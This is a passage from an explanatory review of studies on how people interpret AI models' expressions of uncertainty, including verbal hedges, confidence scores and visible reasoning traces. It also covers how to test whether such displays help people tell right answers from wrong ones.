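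The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

If the explanations of right and wrong answers sounded equally sure, readers had little basis for telling them apart, so these results don't show that people read carelessly. In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers therefore had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each version came in a long form, a short form and a form that gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", so they understood the hedges in the intended order.

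People's confidence also rose with the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the bare statements had 9. People judged the answers no better with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57). Someone who likewise put more trust in longer reasoning traces could do worse than chance, because wrong answers tend to follow longer traces.

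Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used two cut-offs to divide that confidence into low, middling and high, and kept only the responses in which readers had seen doubtful, moderate or sure wording to match. In these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and each participant had seen both matched and mismatched wording, so nobody had used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative. With practice on such a chatbot, people might learn to rely on its hedges more.

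Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge the model, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it, so a hedge may be more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

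### How readings of the same hedge differ

People may respond differently to a hedge depending on whether it is written in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared first-person and impersonal hedges in an AI search engine's answers to medical questions. According to the summary of that study in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

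*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the same experiment differently, as showing that hedges reduced confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. In both accounts, first-person hedges lowered reliance, but the accounts differ on whether hedges also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hedges lower reliance than that they help people spot wrong answers. It also tested reactions to the chatbots of 2024, and people who have since used chatbots every day may respond differently.

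A reader who interprets a hedge as a probability of being right still has to decide how high that probability is. Two people who would act only on a probability of at least 80% will make different decisions if "very likely" means 95% to one and 75% to the other.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines psychological studies going back to 1967 into a table of the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. The values range from 0 for "impossible" through 0.50 for "toss-up" to 0.99 for "definite". Each value is an average, so the table doesn't show how much an individual reader's interpretation might differ from it.

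In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers in seven languages with different degrees of certainty and chose 80 answers per language. Between seven and ten native speakers then gave a lower and an upper limit, instead of a single number, for how likely the AI seemed to consider each answer correct. The table shows the averages over all the answers, from the most doubtful to the most certain.

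| Language | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.7% | 61.3% | 22.6 points |
| French | 37.2% | 62.5% | 25.3 points |
| German | 36.5% | 60.8% | 24.3 points |
| Italian | 47.2% | 68.8% | 21.6 points |
| Hindi | 39.0% | 68.0% | 29.0 points |
| Japanese | 34.3% | 59.9% | 25.7 points |
| Chinese | 41.3% | 65.6% | 24.3 points |

Even a single reader's understanding of a single hedge thus typically covered more than 20 points. To combine several readers, Terranova and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each hedge. If reader $i$ gave the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and $F$ is the curve's cumulative distribution, they chose the curve that maximised

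$$\sum_i \ln\bigl[F(u_i) - F(l_i)\bigr].$$

Each term is higher when more of the curve lies inside that reader's range. When readers' ranges don't overlap, the best curve spreads out to cover them, so it preserves disagreement that an average would not show.

Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most doubtful expressions higher values than English, French and German speakers did. Japanese speakers gave the most certain expressions lower values than speakers of the other languages did. A product that translates its hedges word for word could therefore convey different degrees of confidence in different countries. But the model wrote separate hedges in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases themselves rather than from how people read them.

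The true spread between readers is probably larger. Terranova and colleagues excluded anyone whose range for a highly certain expression started below 40%, or whose range for a very doubtful one ended above 60%. The rule was meant to catch inattention, but it also removes people who read hedges in unusual ways. Three of the ten Hindi speakers were excluded under it.

Models can also use a hedge in cases where a person wouldn't. Duan and colleagues prompted several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to answer with expressions of uncertainty. They then fitted a value to each expression so that the values best predicted which answers were right. In the simplest case, if 80 of 100 answers containing "possible" are right, the fitted value is 0.8. Because some expressions occur too rarely to give a stable value, the method also pulls the values of expressions with similar meanings closer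 together.

Duan and colleagues report that models' answers containing "possible" were often much less uncertain than people would assume. They interpret this as the word meaning something different to models than to people, but the fitted values only describe how often answers with a given hedge were right. A model that used "possible" in many answers to easy questions would get a high value for the word regardless of what it meant to the model.

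People's readings of the models' hedges still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where they did worse than chance.

### What a visible reasoning trace does to readers

Some products show the reasoning trace or a summary of it, which gives readers more to judge than a single hedge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each of the five groups had about 25 people.

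| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. With the trace, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. The trace didn't help them catch wrong answers, but because they accepted more right ones, they told the two apart about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides.

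People accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown arguments for and against the answer. However, each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

People were easily persuaded by a trace they liked. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they rated as helpful, and judged 56% of those answers correctly. For traces they rated as unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. They rated the traces after judging the answers, though, so they may have called a trace helpful because it supported an answer they already believed.

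The experiment didn't test whether people noticed the doubts expressed in a trace. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, some participants felt more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation in the trace, but most others said they trusted the answer more because they understood how the model had reached it. The questions were easy, and people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the plain trace, so the study can't show which reaction leads to better judgments. Pandey and colleagues found that traces without hedges nearly always led to right answers, so people who ignored hesitation on harder questions would miss a useful cue.

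### How to test a display

To find out whether a score, hedge or trace helps people, one needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Some people see these answers with the display and others, chosen at random, see them without it. Everyone decides whether to accept each answer. The test then counts the acceptance of right answers ($A_R$) and wrong answers ($A_W$) separately and takes the difference:

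$$D = A_R - A_W.$$

Suppose a hedge cuts acceptance from 90% to 70% for right answers and from 60% to 40% for wrong ones. $D$, the gap between the two rates, stays at 30 points, so people trust the model less but are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the test had included only wrong answers, the 20-point fall in overreliance would have looked like a success.

As with the highlighted words in Bo and colleagues' experiment, the value of this general caution depends on how often the model is right. If a share $\pi$ of its answers are right, people make the correct decision about accepting them in a share

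$$\pi A_R + (1-\pi)(1 - A_W)$$

of cases. When 80% of the answers are right, the hedge lowers this share from 80% to 68%. When only 20% are right, it raises the share from 50% to 62%. When half are right, as in many experiments, it stays at 65%. A test should therefore use a realistic mix of answers, or recalculate its result for one.

The choice of measure can also change the verdict. The ratio of the two acceptance rates, which Bo and colleagues used to compare disclaimers, rises from 1.5 to 1.75 in this example and so suggests an improvement. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, points the other way. It assumes that each answer seems more or less plausible to a reader, who accepts it above some threshold. If plausibility follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers, the distance between the two distributions is

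$$d' = z(A_R) - z(A_W),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. In the example, $d'$ falls from 1.03 to 0.78. Readers who had only raised their threshold until they accepted 70% of right answers would have accepted 31% of wrong ones, not 40%. Reporting both acceptance rates lets others apply whichever measure suits their purpose.

Poelitz and colleagues ran such a test with a puzzle in which a person can see the target pattern and tells an AI model which pieces to place, but can't see the model's board. They had 210 people in the UK read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and decide whether to accept each placement, undo it, ask the model to explain or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

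| What people saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
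| The original message and the board itself | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

Comparing the two groups that saw hedges separates how well people use hedges from how accurate the hedges are. In one group, the researchers, who knew the correct pieces, hedged about half of the wrong placements. People in this group told right placements from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board, which shows that they could use an accurate hedge well.

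In the other, the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, measured by asking it for a probability for each piece. Of the hedged placements, 69% were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all placements. When a correct placement was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

People distinguished right placements from wrong ones less well with the model's own hedges than with the description alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The hedges would do more harm with a more accurate model. If 80% of placements had been right and people had accepted them at the rates in the table, people would have made the correct decision 71% of the time with the description alone and 58% with the model's hedges.

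Ratings of how much people trust a model are a poor measure of how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly.

Acceptance is also an incomplete measure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies it covers measured reliance, but few directly measured suspicion or checking. A test of a display should also record whether people search for the answer or open its sources.

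### Numbers, words and doubts about a step

Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred a percentage to a label because it seemed more exact. A percentage does specify the degree of confidence more clearly than a label, but it doesn't specify what the confidence is in. A product could explain this with a sentence such as "Of 100 past answers with this score, 85 were right." To say so truthfully, its developer would need answers to similar questions that had been marked right or wrong.

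Verbal hedges leave more room for disagreement than numbers do, but people adjust to them in the right direction without any explanation. Hedges may also convey a model's uncertainty more accurately. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the models' hedges, converted into probabilities with the help of the human ranges, were better calibrated than the numbers the models stated, even though numbers look more precise. Token probabilities were better calibrated than either.

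Flagging doubt about a particular step could show readers what to check. One interviewee suggested putting the doubtful parts of an answer in bold, with a note to fact-check them. The puzzle experiment supports the general idea. Even without a hedge, a precise description of the chosen piece helped people catch errors, because they could compare it with a pattern they knew.

People who can't judge a step themselves may react differently. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. A third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

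People searched the internet and opened the provided links less often when they saw the diagram, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty figures instead of checking for themselves. The diagram didn't make them agree with the model more often. Both the bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Highlighting raised agreement with the model, the opposite of its effect in Bo and colleagues' experiment. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

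These differences can't be attributed to the level of detail alone, because the displays also looked different, and the bar and the diagram used the model's stated uncertainty while the highlighting used token probabilities. An interactive diagram may discourage searching simply because it takes time to explore.

People might keep checking a model's answers if its expressions of doubt are linked to evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from, and a separate user study of how evidence and explanations help people check such a model's verdicts. Warren and colleagues cite that user study as a sign that people engage more with evidence when it is built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button, than when they have to follow a link. If a drug dose is doubtful,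 the interface could show the relevant line of the official leaflet next to it, so the reader can compare the two without leaving the answer.
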